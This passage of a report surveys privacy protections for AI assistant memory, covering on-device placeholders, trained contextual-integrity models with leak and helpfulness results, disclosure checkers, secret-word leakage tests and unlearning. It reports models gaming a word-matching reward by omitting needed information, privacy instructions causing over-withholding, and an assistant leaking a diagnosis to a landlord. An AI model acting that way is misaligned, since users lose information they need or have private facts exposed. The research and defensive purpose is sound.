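*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep private details from the company that runs the memory. A small model on Ruth's device finds the details in each message and replaces them with labels such as EMAIL_1, and the device keeps a list of what each label stands for. The cloud service stores, searches and answers from the labelled text. When a label appears in its reply, the device puts the original back before Ruth sees it. She can protect only passwords and other credentials, add sensitive matters such as health and finance, or include names and contact details as well.

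The team tested this with three existing memory programs, using GPT-4.1 to answer questions about past conversations. With all three levels protected, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. It fell by 8 to 42 points when the details were replaced with asterisks and never restored, and by 3 to 9 points when they were replaced with numbered labels that left out the type of detail. Including the type in the label therefore preserves much of the information the cloud model needs.

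Anything the detector misses reaches the cloud as ordinary text. On a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, the best detector scored 86 on conversations dense with private details and 94 on more typical ones. With GPT-5.2 as the detector, one memory program's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 32.2%, so keeping the loss of accuracy small depends on using a model trained for this job. The best detector took at most about two seconds per message, but it ran on a data-centre processor, not a phone.

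This protects Ruth's card number well against a hacker, a curious employee or a court order served on the operator. It works less well for facts the cloud model has to reason about. A model that receives only a label in place of her diagnosis can't judge whether a recipe suits her condition. The benchmark's questions mostly test whether a system can remember and combine facts, so they probably understate this drawback.

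Placeholders also don't stop an assistant from emailing private information to someone who shouldn't have it. If the cloud model puts the placeholder for Ruth's diagnosis into a message to her landlord, the device will restore the diagnosis unless it also checks the recipient.

### Training models to judge what to share

An operator can instruct a model to be discreet, but the models in CIMemories tended to share everything or nothing when given privacy instructions, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models to judge what to share, using only about 700 invented examples. They first had models reason about which facts a task needs, then trained them with rewards for completing the task and penalties for disclosing anything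 inappropriate.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results on PrivacyLens, the scenario test that Goel and colleagues also used. Another model graded helpfulness out of 3.

| Model | Leak rate: original | Leak rate: told to reason first | Leak rate: trained | Helpfulness: original, reasoning, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
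| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

Training cut leaks by about a third in three of the models, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Llama did not improve, but it already leaked little and was the least helpful. The other three still leaked in nearly a third of cases or more after training.

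Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, repeated the training on other models and found a larger loss of useful content. The reward program checks the answer for listed words, and a model can earn a higher reward partly by including less information. For an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the share of answers that leaked something fell from 74.6% to 42.9%, but the share that left out something the task needed rose from 41.2% to 54.2%.

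Tamber and colleagues therefore based their own reward on human judgment. They recruited 599 people to mark leaks and omissions in pairs of answers and explain their choices, and a judging model used these notes to score new answers. The same Qwen3 model, trained with this reward, leaked in 41.2% of answers and left out something necessary in 48.8%. It avoided both faults in 28.1% of answers, compared with 25.7% under the word-matching reward and 13.3% before training.

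Large general models did far better even without this training. Given only a privacy instruction, GPT-5.5 avoided both faults in 70.7% of answers. The same kind of instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% but raised its omissions from 10.8% to 16.5%. Neither team trained a model of that size, so how much the method would help one is unknown. Disagreement among annotators also limits how well any model can do, since pairs of them agreed only 78% of the time on whether an answer leaked.

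A separate check can reduce leaks without retraining the model. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker lists each flow of information in a task, with its sender, recipient, subject and terms, and decides whether to allow it. On PrivacyLens, it cut GPT-4o's leaks from 33.1% to 8.3%. In *PiSAs*' workplace tests, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's inappropriate disclosures from 24.8% to 6%, but the share of necessary facts the model passed on also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%.

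### What the protections cost

These methods can't be strictly ranked, because each team measured usefulness differently. Among the methods that hide anything, placeholders have the smallest measured loss of usefulness, since the owner still gets every fact back. Sorting by topic doesn't reduce usefulness, but it prevents few leaks. Strict filtering of either the memories or the answer prevents many more leaks, but it also removes a lot that the user wanted. Nobody has measured how much the audience rule's overblocking matters in daily use, and Liu makes no claim about the quality of the answers.

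For Ruth's assistant, combining methods makes more sense than using any one alone. Placeholders could hide her credentials from the operator, the audience rule could separate her conversations with different people, and a check on the recipient could catch the email to her landlord. I know of no test of all three together, and their drawbacks might add up.

### Traces in ordinary answers

A message can also reveal a memory without stating it, as Fairoze and colleagues showed with their trained classifier. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) demonstrate this more simply. They gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. Another model then read two stories and picked the one written by a model given a particular secret word. Guessing would be right half the time.

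The secret word never appeared in a story, but the best guessers were right up to 79% of the time. For example, a model told to keep "lighthouse" secret wrote about an old man polishing a great lens at the top of a spiral staircase. When models were told more strictly to avoid every association with the secret, their stories usually moved so far from it that the guesser picked the wrong word. With GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its answers would have given the right word 91% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set most of its stories in this test in a lighthouse, except when the secret was "lighthouse".

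Short jokes and most essays leaked nothing. A brief, businesslike email may therefore leak less than a story, though the classifier did find traces of leakage in ordinary messages.

Fairoze and colleagues argue that a defence would have to make the model's answers almost the same whatever the secret is. For a request p, a reply r and any two possible secrets s and s′, that means

Pr[r | p, s] ≈ Pr[r | p, s′]

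This resembles the definition of differential privacy, applied to one answer instead of a trained model. For a short number, one proposal is to train a model to write the protected value as often as it would by chance. For a sentence about a person's life, nobody can list all the alternatives that the answers would have to match. Ordinary training may increase leakage, because an open model leaked more about a two-digit secret after its later stages of training than before them.

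Leaving the secret out of the input makes the two probabilities exactly equal, because a reply can't depend on text the model never received. The audience rule does this for every fact it excludes. Liu's software also gives the same "not found" response whether a fact is missing or forbidden, so a refusal doesn't reveal whether the fact is stored. Placeholders keep the hidden value out of the input, but not the fact that Ruth has a diagnosis. Topic headings and training leave the secret in the input, and a filter on the answer can catch only information it recognizes in the text.

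Excluding one note doesn't remove clues to it from other notes, as the MemJoin tests of combined memories showed. Sometimes the task itself reveals the fact. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by showing a model only an assistant's draft reply and asking what the reply suggests about the sender. If Ruth's assistant requests a low-salt meal for her at a conference, the organizer may guess that she has high blood pressure. The assistant can't prevent that without dropping the request.

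### Where differential privacy still helps

Differential privacy is suitable when a provider learns from many users at once, for example by training a shared model on their chats. However, user-level protection would be expensive for a large chat model.

Ruth's settings determine whether her chats enter such training. The opt-out defaults that Mireshghallah and Li found at OpenAI and Anthropic date from September 2025. No comparable review for 2026 has turned up, so the setting in a user's own account is the best guide.

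Published statistics are much easier to protect. Suppose a provider wants to announce how many users have a saved note about their health. Ruth can change that count by at most 1. The provider adds random noise x to the count, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|), which satisfies the definition for that ε. At ε = 1, the noise shifts the count up or down by one person on average, which is negligible in a count of 40,000. If Ruth counts towards ten such statistics, the total ε is 10, so the provider has to limit how many it releases or add more noise to each.

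### If memory moves into the weights

An operator could also train a small adapter on each user's text instead of pasting notes into the input. Deleting a fact would then be harder, because there would be no single line to remove.

The simplest way to delete a message is to discard the adapter and its backups, which also erases everything else the adapter learned. The operator can then train a new one on the text that Ruth hasn't deleted. This removes the message's influence completely and is feasible for a small adapter. However, the operator has to keep the remaining text, so moving memory into weights doesn't get rid of the database. If the operator retrains only once a month, a deleted message could keep influencing her assistant's answers for weeks.

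Unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the existing weights until the model stops reproducing the text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Patil, Hase and Bansal as evidence that supposedly deleted facts may still be recoverable. An attacker can rephrase the question or read the model's intermediate layers, where the old answer may survive even when it is missing from the final output.

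We found no test from 2025 or 2026 that tries to recover deleted messages from one person's adapter. An operator could run one by planting a canary (a made-up secret) in the training text, unlearning it, and comparing the canary's exposure score with its score in an adapter trained without it. A low score would show resistance to only one kind of attack, so retraining without the deleted text is safer for a bank password or a diagnosis. Neither unlearning nor retraining removes the text from existing copies of the old adapter.
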